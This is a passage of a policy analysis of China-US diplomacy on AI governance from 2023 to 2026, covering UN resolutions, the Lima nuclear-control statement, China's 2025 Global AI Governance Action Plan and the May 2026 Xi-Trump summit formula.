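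Beijing also got less than it wanted on the role of the United Nations. Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, told reporters that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI, according to *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024). The resolution supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation, which is a much smaller claim.

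The American text also calls on governments to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. China co-sponsored the text despite this language, which it might have been expected to resist. Perhaps it accepted the language because each government would judge its own compliance.

Fu thanked the United States for its positive role and said he hoped for closer cooperation. At the same press conference he attacked a rule that the Treasury Department had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He argued that such measures did not foster the inclusive business environment that the new resolution called for. The United States evidently considered that clause compatible with its controls, since it had co-sponsored the resolution. The two governments had agreed on wording that let both continue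 their existing policies.

### Nuclear weapons, Taiwan and the Lima statement

China and the United States held a round of talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, shortly before Woodside. On 17 July 2024, Lin Jian announced that China was putting off the next round because Washington kept selling arms to Taiwan. Beijing had made the same kind of link when it shut the defense hotline over earlier sales.

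Taiwan may not have been the only reason. RSIS cites estimates of about 500 Chinese warheads and 3,708 American ones. A government with far fewer weapons and a fast-growing stockpile gains little from talks that might limit or expose that stockpile, so Beijing could give up these talks and present the decision as a protest. It did not suspend the AI dialogue, and six weeks later it indicated that there would be a second round. So Beijing did not automatically end every conversation about risk over an arms sale.

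Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024), published the day before the Geneva talks, reported that the United States was urging China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. Beijing did not agree to any wording until 16 November 2024, when Xi and Biden met in Lima, six months after Geneva and a year after Woodside. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* noted that the agreement followed months of reported Chinese resistance to discussing nuclear arms at all.

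According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi affirmed a need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The main Chinese readout has nearly the same words, with "stressed" for "affirmed". This is unusually close agreement for two governments whose readouts of the same meeting often seem very different.

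They agreed less closely on the surrounding sentences. The American readout also mentions the risks of AI systems and the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The main Chinese readout, which Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints beside the American one, mentions neither. Both points appear in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a longer account that the spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave the next day. Beijing was thus willing to confirm them but not to give them the same prominence. Its reluctance is a little odd, because the words "prudent and responsible" had appeared in Xi's own initiative the year before.

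The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still classify a radar signal as an incoming missile, choose targets and recommend an attack, as long as a person gave the final order. The statement does not mention conventional weapons and provides no way to check what either military has installed. Each government reported the agreement in its own readout, and the two did not sign a joint document.

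Sullivan called the agreement a start, distinguished it from arms control and would not predict further steps, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). He told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons, and that the longer-term danger was two nuclear powers unable to agree on "basically anything" in the field. Asked whether China's position had moved, he said only that the two sides now had an agreement they had not had at Woodside. Although the statement did not revive the arms control talks, it gave the two governments a principle on human control that they could return to in 2026.

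At the Lima meeting, Xi accepted one narrow guardrail of the American kind, but he also applied the term to four Chinese red lines: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and political system, and its right to development. He called these "the most important guardrails and safety nets" for the relationship. Han and Yang, reporting for Xinhua in Chinese, write that he used *fanghulan*, the ordinary word for a guardrail. Like the guardrail Zhao Lijian had described in 2021, the red lines would restrain only the United States.

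### The military AI declarations

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China endorsed the general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". China attended but did not endorse it.

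The Seoul blueprint has a passage on nuclear weapons. A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan why Beijing had accepted there what it had refused in Seoul two months earlier, and he said that was a question for the Chinese. The difference in wording may be part of the answer. The Seoul passage calls for human control and involvement in the actions that inform and carry out a nuclear decision, which could include early warning and the transmission of orders. The Lima statement covers only the decision, so China could agree to it without accepting any limit on the software that advises its commanders.

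The forum probably mattered too. Fu had said in July 2024 that China broadly supported the idea of a General Assembly resolution on military AI and was taking an active part in the Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons. Beijing was therefore willing to discuss the subject with other countries. It may have preferred to do so at the United Nations, where it has more influence over the drafting, or in a meeting between presidents, where only one other government had to agree to the wording.

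At the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments attending endorsed the declaration. China again declined, and this time the United States did too.

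## The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025

Since 2021, Beijing had been responding to a Biden administration that wanted to compete within limits. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his officials talked about winning and at first showed little interest in agreeing on limits with anyone. China's main statement on AI that year was the Global AI Governance Action Plan, a list of thirteen proposals published in Shanghai on 26 July, three days after the White House published its own plan. Most of the proposals are about spreading AI, and only one is wholly about safety.

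### Vance's speech in Paris

US Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley meeting, on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. He also warned against Chinese technology without naming China, saying that working with authoritarian regimes on AI meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", as Space Daily quoted him. China was among 61 signatories of the summit's closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain did not sign, according to Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025).

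The next day a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the missing American signature and about Vance's claims that authoritarian governments use AI to control their citizens and that they subsidize cheap technology exports. Guo did not address any of these directly. He said that China took AI safety seriously, had helped developing countries, and wanted AI to be open source and easier to obtain. He also said that China objected to dividing countries by ideology, defining national security too broadly, and politicizing trade and technology (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025* (2025)).

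This answer was mild compared with Qin Gang's in 2023, but open source, help for developing countries and opposition to barriers all reappeared in the Action Plan five months later.

### Two plans in one week

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, released on 23 July, is openly competitive. It opens by saying the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The longer introduction, excerpted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), compares this contest to the space race and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards.

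The part on diplomacy and security mattered most to Beijing. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the full text, includes proposals to track where exported chips end up and to control more of the components in chipmaking machines. Washington would also press allies to adopt its controls, with tariffs among the possible penalties for those that sold China what American companies could not. The administration was pursuing competition without guardrails for the time being, and this part of the plan contains no proposal for talks with China about AI risks.

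Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote in *Behind America's New AI Policy* (2025) that Trump's administration, like Biden's, aimed to keep America's technological lead and win a global competition.

The two plans have very different stated aims, as their wording shows. The Chinese column uses the official English text of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

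| | America's AI Action Plan | The Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | "to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" | "advancing global AI development and governance" |
| International bodies | "counter authoritarian influence" | "take the U.N. as the main channel" |
| Trade in technology | "strong export controls on sensitive technologies" | "reduce and remove technology barriers" |
| Who gets help | "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" | "countries, especially the Global South" |
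| Who is to act | Named federal agencies | "all parties" |

Graham Brookie, in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, a collection of expert comments on both plans, thought the timing was no coincidence. But it may have been less deliberate than it looked, since the Shanghai conference is held every year and Chinese officials had probably settled on their plan's thirteen actions before they could read the American plan. The Action Plan is better read as a reply to several years of American policy than to the plan Washington had released three days earlier.

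The comparison also flatters China somewhat, because the American plan gives instructions to federal agencies while the Chinese one appeals to the world, and governments are usually more generous in appeals. The Action Plan alone does not show how hard China competes, since China's domestic program is in other documents, including its guidelines for spreading AI through the economy and its current five-year plan. The five-year plan covers models, chips, cloud computing and applications, according to Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report by a team at Fudan University in Shanghai.

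### Who issued the Action Plan

The Action Plan came out in the name of the 2025 World AI Conference and its High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. Li Qiang, China's premier and second-ranking leader, opened the conference, which gave the plan strong political backing. But Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, pointed out in its newsletter *Special Edition* (2025) that the central government did not issue the plan directly and that no agency was publicly responsible for carrying it out.

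It is also unclear who agreed to the plan. At a Foreign Ministry briefing three days later, a reporter from Shenzhen TV said the meeting had "adopted" it (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on July 29, 2025* (2025)). That would suggest that the foreign governments present had approved it. The ministry's text uses only the word "published" and lists no signatories. More than 30 countries and international organizations attended a ministerial meeting at the conference, but Concordia AI reported no immediate results from it.

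China then took the plan to the United Nations. In *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General*, the Spanish edition of the letter, China's ambassador, Fu (2025), asked the Secretary-General to circulate the plan as a General Assembly document. The letter presents the plan as a further step in carrying out the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024. Beijing had formally backed the plan, but the Assembly had not endorsed it, since circulating a letter does not require a vote.

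### The thirteen actions

The plan lists six principles before its thirteen actions. The principles are AI for good and in the service of humanity, respect for national sovereignty, alignment with development goals, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation.

Actions 1, 2, 3 and 9 promote the development and use of AI. Action 1 is a general call to governments, companies and citizens to develop and spread the technology. Action 2 supports joint research platforms and "bold experimentation". Action 3 covers particular industries, from farming to self-driving cars. Under Action 9, hospitals, schools and transport services would be among the first to adopt reliable AI, and public bodies would regularly check these systems for safety.

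Actions 4, 6 and 7 deal with the infrastructure and data that AI needs. Action 4 covers clean power, networks, data centers and a "unified computing power standard system", which the plan does not define. Such a standard might let customers measure and combine the output of chips from different makers. That could help Chinese chip companies, because many developers have written their software for American chips and would rather not rewrite it.

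Action 6 supports the "lawful, orderly and free flow of data" and a possible global platform for sharing it. The words "lawful" and "orderly" allow for China's restrictions on sending data abroad. Iria Puyosa, another contributor to the Atlantic Council collection, observes that security language in Chinese data policy often indicates a wish to keep data under state control. Action 7 proposes joint standards for the energy and water that AI consumes, and encourages low-power chips and more efficient algorithms.

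**Open source.** Developers of an open model publish its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can download, run and alter it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a cheap and capable open model, which made open source a good subject for Chinese diplomacy. Action 5 of the plan promotes cross-border open-source communities and the sharing of technical documents. It also calls for safety guidelines for these communities but does not specify what they should contain. It would be hard to make open models safe through guidelines, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards.

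Washington also favored open models in its plan, because they might become global standards and it wanted those standards "founded on American values". Each government therefore supported open source partly because it hoped other countries would build on its companies' models.

Action 8 supports the International Telecommunication Union and two other international bodies that write technical standards, and emphasizes the role of industry. A company whose methods become the standard can sell abroad without redesigning its product, while its competitors have to adapt theirs. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), a summary by the American standards institute, also counts the proposals on computing power and energy use as standards work. The American plan accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

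**Safety.** Action 10, on risk assessment, testing, traceability and emergency response, is the only one wholly about safety.

**Support for developing countries.** Action 11 presents the United Nations as the main channel for helping developing countries close the digital divide. Action 12 encourages leading AI countries to help them through infrastructure projects, joint laboratories, training and shared datasets. Action 13 more broadly encourages companies, think tanks and researchers from different countries to exchange experience and cooperate on specific problems, including safety.

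Eight of the plan's thirteen actions (1 to 6, 9 and 12) mainly concern developing AI or widening access to it, and one mainly concerns safety. The other four cover energy, standards, the United Nations and participation. Action 11 could also belong in the first group, making nine, because its stated goal is to help developing countries catch up. Seven actions besides the safety one (5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12 and 13) mention safety at least briefly, though action 6 mentions only data security and privacy.

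### What the safety action requires

The first of Action 10's six sentences calls on governments and others to assess AI risks promptly, prepare responses and build a widely recognized safety framework. The second contains most of the practical measures, including "categorized and tiered" management, in which regulators sort AI systems by use and degree of risk, then apply stricter rules to the more dangerous ones. A program that recommends films might face almost no checks, while one that controls a power station would need extensive trials. The second sentence also proposes a system for testing and evaluating risks, but does not specify which risks, who would run the tests or what score should stop a company from releasing a model.

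The second sentence also covers information sharing, but the official English version is weaker than the Chinese original. Xinhua's Chinese text refers to sharing information about threats and building mechanisms for emergency response, while the official English refers only to "the sharing of information" and developing an emergency response. The unofficial translation in Digital Watch's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) keeps both details. A mechanism implies that somebody is responsible for sending and receiving warnings. This passage is the closest the plan comes to an incident channel, although the wording could equally describe cybersecurity officials exchanging details of new malware.

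The third sentence is about securing personal and training data, and the fourth is about spending more on research, including research into why models produce the answers they do. The fifth is about traceability. For instance, a company might keep records that let investigators connect a forged video to the service and account that produced it. Such records would help the police find dissidents as well as fraudsters, and the text does not limit who may see them. The sixth sentence supports open platforms for sharing good practice.

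None of this commits anyone to act. In English each sentence begins "We need to", and it is unclear who "we" are. The Chinese sentences have no subject, which is common in Chinese official lists of tasks. Two of the six propose only to "explore" an idea. There are no deadlines, budget or penalties, so a government that did nothing could not be in breach. Nobody is responsible for verifying what governments or companies do.

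Action 12 proposes a more useful idea, "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". If Kenya recognized a Chinese laboratory's tests of an AI model, it could accept the results instead of testing the model again. But the two countries would first have to agree on the tests, and Kenya would need a way to know that the laboratory had run them honestly. The plan offers these platforms as help for developing countries, so they might not involve comparing results with the United States.

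The plan does not address military AI, and it has no separate provisions for frontier models, the most capable systems at any given time, or for the possibility that people lose control of one. "Controllability" appears in the preamble and among the principles, but none of the plan's actions sets out how to secure it. The plan covers these issues less fully than Xi's 2023 initiative, which called for AI to always remain under human control and for major countries to be prudent with military uses.

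Chinese officials and scientists also discussed these dangers. At the same conference, Li said that humans should always control AI. Zheng Nanning, an academician who had briefed the Politburo in April, warned there that AI that directs its own training could develop in ways people cannot predict and control. Yu Xiaohui, the head of a government-affiliated research institute, spoke about the misuse of AI in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Concordia AI, which reported all three speeches, also helped the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory write a framework for severe risks such as deception and self-replication. A companion study tested 18 leading models for signs of these risks.

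It is hard to know why so little of this reached the Action Plan. One possible explanation is that the plan was meant mainly for developing countries, most of which do not build frontier models and may care more about getting access to one. The plan also left out military AI, as the two UN resolutions of 2024 had done. Another possible explanation is that frontier safety is a lower priority for Beijing than growth, which is the conclusion of AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025). Its evidence includes the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions launched in Paris in February 2025. The association's founding document supports warning thresholds for AI that could threaten humanity's existence, but the association had no budget or dedicated staff.

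Despite Vance's speech, the American plan is more precise about frontier models than the Chinese one. It directs named agencies to test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It would also require institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers. These national measures would not restrain China, but they are specific enough that an official could be asked whether they had been carried out.

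### How the plan answers the competition frame

The Action Plan does not use the word "competition" or mention the United States. Its response to the competition frame is mainly to describe AI as a shared good rather than a prize, which the official English calls "an international public good that benefits humanity". In economics, a public good is one that many people can use at once and that nobody can easily withhold. A published model comes fairly close to this definition because copying it leaves the original intact, but a data center does not, because its owner can turn customers away and its computing capacity is limited.

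Xinhua's Chinese text says more cautiously that AI "can also be" (*ye keyi shi*) a public good. That claim is easier to defend because it leaves open whether companies and governments will choose to share what they have. The English version, which most foreign diplomats will have read, describes AI as already being a public good, which is still only a hope.

Sovereignty is the second of the six principles. It is an assurance to developing countries that help with AI will not come with demands about their laws, and it also protects Beijing's censorship at home. But it is an awkward principle to use against export controls, because if every government may decide its own AI policy, Washington may presumably decide which chips its companies sell.

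The case against the controls therefore has to rely on the line in action 2 about removing technology barriers. That line is much milder than the 2023 initiative, which attacked exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures". Action 5 is milder still, since it supports the open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology. American officials consider advanced chips sensitive, so they could accept that clause without selling any more of them. China could also use it to justify its own restrictions.

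Beijing may have softened the language to attract other governments, as it had with its UN resolution the year before, but it did not withdraw the older complaints. In November 2025, it submitted the text of the 2023 initiative to a UN panel on science and technology as its contribution on AI (China, 2025).

Making the United Nations the main channel would give China a practical advantage. Every country has one vote in the General Assembly, where developing countries are the majority, so America's lead in chips counts for less there than in the G7. Kenton Thibaut writes in the Atlantic Council collection that Beijing has worked for years to build coalitions of these countries that will vote with it. Action 11 also supports two UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. UN members had already agreed in 2024 to create both, so China was backing a position that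 most governments shared.

### The arguments over the plan

Two Chinese scholars argued for the plan in state media in August 2025. Neither spoke for the government, but their arguments stayed close to official language.

Liang Zheng, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua, contrasted the Action Plan with the American one, which he said had unmistakable "geopolitical undertones". In *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, a column for Xinhua, Liang (2025) counted 20 uses of "global" in the Action Plan, 16 of "international" and 21 of words such as "cooperation" and "exchange". These counts show only which words the drafters favoured. His stronger argument was that existing agreements on AI were fragile, "weakly binding" and unevenly carried out, and that the world needed to move from shared values to action. He was right about the existing agreements, but the Action Plan isn't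 binding either. He also wrote that AI was fast approaching a "technological singularity", when technological growth becomes uncontrollable. If he meant this, it is strange that he did not object to the Action Plan's lack of any provision for it.

In *A new paradigm*, a column for *China Daily*, Liu Dian (2025), a research fellow at Fudan, argued that the plan moved the purpose of AI governance from the technology itself to development. Liu praised tiered management as an alternative to uniform rules, and traceability as a way to supervise a system throughout its life. In Liu's account, joint laboratories, recognized tests and training would support one another, giving a country equipment, a way to judge products and people able to use both. The design is sensible, but it would need money and an organization to run it. The plan supplied neither, although Li proposed a new international body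 the same day.

The best argument for the plan's priorities is that a country without reliable electricity or computing power can do little with a rule about frontier models. It first needs access, and then people who can tell whether a system works. Internet Policy Review's *From innovation to deployment*, which comes from outside the Chinese state press, similarly argues that China's emphasis on deploying AI could speed up digital inclusion in the Global South. This is a good reason to include eight or nine actions on development, but it does not explain why the single action on safety had to be so vague, especially when Chinese laboratories build some of the world's strongest models.

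Foreign critics worried more about influence. Brookie believes China ultimately wants to replace today's international order, in which companies and civil groups share in decisions, with one centered on state control. The plan only partly supports this view. Action 11 describes a "multilateral" system, which normally means one run by governments, but action 13 is titled "Building an inclusive multi-stakeholder governance model" and invites companies and researchers to take part. Brookie's argument depends more on how Beijing governs technology at home than on the plan's text.

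Basu (2026) makes the criticism more concrete in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. A Chinese company's language model might censor, in any country where people use it, material on subjects such as the right to protest. Training programs and cheap infrastructure would spread such systems, and Chinese diplomacy at the United Nations would make the state control behind them look normal. Thibaut likewise points to Huawei's packages of AI equipment for governments, which often come with financing and with training that promotes Chinese approaches to governing technology.

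A Chinese defender of the plan could answer that Washington wants influence too. The American plan proposes exporting a complete package of American chips, models and standards, and Thibaut herself thinks it is trying to create dependence on American products. Open models also give the user some protection. A government can keep a copy of a DeepSeek model, run it on its own machines and retrain it to answer questions the original doesn't answer. It can do none of this with a closed American service.

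Malaysia shows the limits of this protection. Yao describes its national AI system as sovereign and autonomous, partly because local engineers have adapted Chinese open models. But the company that runs the infrastructure uses Chinese AI chips. Malaysia can keep the models whatever Beijing does, but it will need a supplier for new chips, as would a country that bought American ones.

The Fudan report also responds to the charge that the plan is only words. It finds that global governance has been moving from principles to institutions and projects since July 2025. The UN panel now has 40 experts, and the first global dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. But UN members had agreed on both bodies before the Action Plan existed, so these developments are weak evidence of its effect. The research center behind the report is also not neutral, since it opened at the same ceremony as the Action Plan,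 according to the Shanghai government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025).

The report complains that Western governments have been giving AI safety less attention. It does not apply the same test to the Action Plan.

Support from other governments would be better evidence than either side's description of the plan. Basu found that by May 2026 developing countries were using some Chinese AI products and attending Chinese seminars, but had not explicitly endorsed Beijing's diplomatic program or the new institutions it proposed. Basu expected most of them to keep dealing with China, Europe and the United States at the same time. Two months later, Beijing asked governments to sign a treaty, the next test of their support.

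## The May 2026 summit and Beijing's acceptance of competition within limits

On 14 May 2026, during Donald Trump's state visit to Beijing, Xi Jinping announced that the two presidents had agreed to build "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xi's definition of the phrase includes competition, provided it stays within limits. Since 2021, Chinese officials had objected to Americans describing the whole relationship as a competition, so analysts disagree about whether Beijing has accepted managed competition or found a more effective way to resist it.

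### The four parts of the formula

Xi defined constructive strategic stability as four kinds of stability. There are two official English translations, one in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) and one in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat expounds on new vision of China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese wording here comes from a *People's Daily* explainer.

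| Chinese | Foreign Ministry | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| 合作为主的积极稳定 | "positive stability with cooperation as the mainstay" | "positive stability with cooperation as the mainstay" |
| 竞争有度的良性稳定 | "healthy stability with competition within proper limits" | "sound stability with moderate competition" |
| 分歧可控的常态稳定 | "constant stability with manageable differences" | "constant stability with manageable differences" |
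| 和平可期的持久稳定 | "lasting stability with expectable peace" | "enduring stability with promises of peace" |

Wang Yi explained the formula to the press the next day, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). Cooperation came first, he said, because neither economy could cut the other out or prosper without it. Manageable differences meant both governments should keep their policies steady so relations would not be "like a roller coaster". Both Xi and Wang said the formula would guide relations for three years and beyond, which covers the rest of Trump's term.

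Chinese leaders use set phrases like this, called *tifa*, to tell officials how to describe a subject and what to prioritize. Clarke (2026), a China specialist at the University of Technology Sydney, treats "constructive strategic stability" as a new *tifa* for the whole relationship. Lower-level officials will therefore repeat it whether or not relations are stable.

The phrase may not be entirely Chinese in origin. Wu (2026), in *Sino-US relations after Xi-Trump summit*, reports that the American side suggested "strategic stability" while preparing for the visit and the Chinese side added "constructive". Wu Xinbo directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University and attended the state banquet, so he may well know how the phrase came about. But he also uses the story as evidence that Washington now prefers stability to competition. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment instead attribute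 the framework to Beijing and describe Trump's acceptance of it as unexpected. Both accounts could be true if the Americans suggested "strategic stability" and Beijing defined what it meant.

In the Cold War, strategic stability meant that neither Washington nor Moscow could gain by striking first with nuclear weapons, because the other could still destroy it in return. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* points out that Beijing's version is as much about politics and economics as about the military balance. Shen Yi, another Fudan scholar, said in an interview that the new concept also requires the two countries to keep supply chains open and prevent technological cooperation from breaking apart. The interview is translated in *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump*, from Tracking People's Daily, a newsletter on Chinese official media. By Shen's definition,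 an American ban on selling a chip to China directly threatens strategic stability, though it would hardly affect it in the Cold War sense.

### Translating the clause on competition

The Chinese clause on competition reads *jingzheng you du de liangxing wending*. *Jingzheng* means competition and *liangxing wending* means benign or healthy stability. *You du* literally means "having measure" and can suggest restraint in how hard one competes or bounds that one does not cross. Xinhua's translation, "moderate competition", emphasizes restraint, while the ministry's, "competition within proper limits", emphasizes bounds. Reuters' *President Xi Jinping lauds 'new positioning' in Chinese ties with US* uses "measured competition", which keeps more of the ambiguity.

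If competition has to be moderate, both countries should presumably compete less hard. A Chinese laboratory that tried to overtake every American one within a year might be going too far even if it broke no rules. If competition only has to stay within proper limits, the laboratory can try as hard as it likes, and the governments will argue about methods, such as stealing a rival's model or barring a rival from buying chips. Somebody also has to decide which limits are proper, and the Chinese phrase has no separate word for "proper".

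Wang's explanation fits the ministry's translation better. He said the two countries should "compete fairly in compliance with rules", without specifying whose rules, and that each should aim to outdo itself. A "Zhong Sheng" commentary in *People's Daily*, which Tracking People's Daily also translated, compared proper competition to a track meet and the wrong kind to a boxing match. It condemned gaining an advantage by "tying the hands and feet of others". Qin Gang had used much the same image in 2023, when he accused the United States of tripping the other runner.

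However, Diao Daming, a professor at Renmin University, wrote in *People's Daily* that competition between the two countries must be *shidu*, or moderate. Chinese writers evidently don't keep the two meanings strictly apart, and the two official translations probably don't reflect a policy dispute. *New vision set out for bilateral engagement* (Cao, 2026), a *China Daily* account of the talks, uses Xinhua's wording without suggesting that the choice matters.

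Beijing also kept its old objection to treating the two countries as rivals. Wang said that competition between major countries was nothing new but that relations between China and the United States "should not be defined by competition". Cao reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should be "partners, not rivals". *People's Daily* explained the clause on competition by quoting a speech Xi gave in the United States in November 2023, in which he warned that treating the other country as one's main competitor would lead to wrong policies. A reader who saw only that passage might not realize that the clause permits competition.

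The change from earlier statements is fairly small but real. Spokespeople had long said that competition existed, and at Woodside both governments had promised to manage the "competitive aspects" of the relationship. In 2023 Xi had told Blinken only that competition did not represent the trend of the times, but in 2026 Xi himself included it in his definition of a good relationship.

### The White House and Chinese accounts

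The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published three days after the talks, contains the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability" but adds that this relationship should rest on "fairness and reciprocity". It does not mention the four parts or use the word "competition". Most of the document is about trade, including an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm goods. The White House called two new boards, for trade and investment, the cornerstone of the agreement.

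American officials seem to have treated the wording more casually than the Chinese did. VOA's *Trump and Xi Find Areas of Common Ground*, a US government editorial, repeats the sentence about fairness and reciprocity but leaves out "constructive", the word Wu says Beijing added.

On 18 May a reporter for the state broadcaster CCTV asked Guo Jiakun about the American fact sheet. Guo neither confirmed nor disputed its list of purchases, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 18, 2026* (2026). He began with the "new vision" and said China would work with the United States to "fully and accurately implement" what the presidents had agreed. He may have been politely suggesting that the American list was incomplete. Asked whether the two leaders had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearizing North Korea, as the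 White House claimed, he said only that China's policy had not changed.

In his briefing, Wang gave the most demanding version of the formula, saying the "bottom line" was for both sides to abide by the three joint communiqués and respect each other's social systems, development paths, core interests and right to development. The two governments issued the communiqués in 1972, 1979 and 1982 to establish relations and set out how they would deal with Taiwan. In the 1982 communiqué, Washington said it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. "Core interests" is Beijing's term for matters on which it will not compromise, above all Taiwan.

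These conditions closely resemble the four red lines that Xi had described in Lima as the most important guardrails, as Han and Yang reported. Wang left out "democracy and human rights" as a separate item, though respect for each other's social systems covers most of it. He worded the conditions as duties of both countries, but in practice they would restrain the United States more, because it sells weapons to Taiwan and limits the chips that Chinese companies can buy.

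Clarke takes Wang's bottom line as an indication of the "proper limits" on competition. Wang, however, stated it when explaining the part about peace, and in the English text quoted by Tracking People's Daily he introduced it with "To prevent this from happening", where "this" is conflict. Strictly, then, these are his conditions for avoiding war, and the only limits he stated on competition are fairness, compliance with rules and the rejection of zero-sum games. Clarke's inference is still reasonable, because Beijing says that chip controls violate its right to development, so a government that respected Wang's conditions could not use them to compete.

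The difference would be obvious if Washington approved a large arms sale to Taiwan. An American official could describe the sale as deterrence, part of ordinary competition, and still expect the guardrails to keep working. By Wang's definition, the sale would violate the terms for stability.

### AI at the summit

The main accounts of the summit (the Chinese readout, Wang's long briefing and the White House fact sheet) do not mention AI, although both governments later confirmed that the leaders had discussed it. Xi's list of areas for more cooperation included health, agriculture and tourism.

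In an interview on the way home, Trump brought up AI himself, saying that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a detailed review by three research assistants at Fudan University's center for AI governance. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals.

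Bessent also said that Washington could hold these talks because "we are in the lead". His position was close to Campbell and Sullivan's original idea of managed competition. He wanted to put American values into the best practices and spread those practices to the rest of the world. The Fudan researchers noticed this ambition but thought the focus on non-state actors made the protocol easier for both governments to accept, since it described a shared threat and left aside the two countries' military rivalry.

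The Chinese confirmation came on 19 May, again in response to a question from CCTV. Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to "launch government-to-government dialogue", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026). He called the two countries "leading AI powers" that should promote AI's development and improve its governance. He did not use the word "guardrails", mention terrorists, or refer to the 2024 Geneva talks, which the Fudan researchers regard as the first round of the same dialogue.

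Guo's answer committed Beijing to talks but not to an agenda. It had much less authority than Xi's readout or Wang's briefing, where Beijing could have mentioned AI if it had wanted to emphasize it, though the governments may simply not have settled the details in time. The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) noted that the White House was also accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and that Beijing had blocked Meta's purchase of a Chinese-founded AI agent tool.

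### Has Beijing accepted managed competition?

On one reading, Beijing has accepted managed competition and rejects only the American name for it. Clarke writes that Beijing clearly sees the relationship as competitive and now wants limits on that competition, whereas during most of Biden's term the American side appeared more interested in guardrails. Liu sums up the summit: "Washington wants managed trade. Beijing wants managed competition." In Asia Society's *China 5*, Lizzi C. Lee writes that the formula lets China seek guardrails while presenting itself as an equal, and leaves room for cooperation on AI safety.

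Several Chinese scholars support this reading. Shen said that the framework "neither avoids competition" nor indulges the fantasy of returning to the past, and that competition needs boundaries, rules and bottom lines. Wang Dong of Peking University made the same point in the language of guardrails, which Qin had ridiculed three years earlier (Peking University, *New Positioning Sets Guardrails for China-US Relations While Expanding Shared Interests*, 2026). Fred Teng, who runs an American institute and does not speak for Beijing, wrote in *A new vision of China-U.S. relations* (2026) that competition between major powers was normal but "must be bounded". The state magazine *Beijing Review* was at least willing to publish his argument.

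Analysts give different reasons for the change. Lee attributes it to both confidence and anxiety. China wanted recognition as an equal, but it also worried about wider turmoil from the war in Iran, the risk that unmanaged competition would end in confrontation, and its slowing economy. Retail sales in April were only 0.2 percent higher than a year earlier. Clarke emphasizes a Chinese view that the United States is declining and has become more willing to use force to compensate. If Chinese leaders believe this, they have more reason to want guardrails than they did during Biden's presidency, when Xi said time was on China's side.

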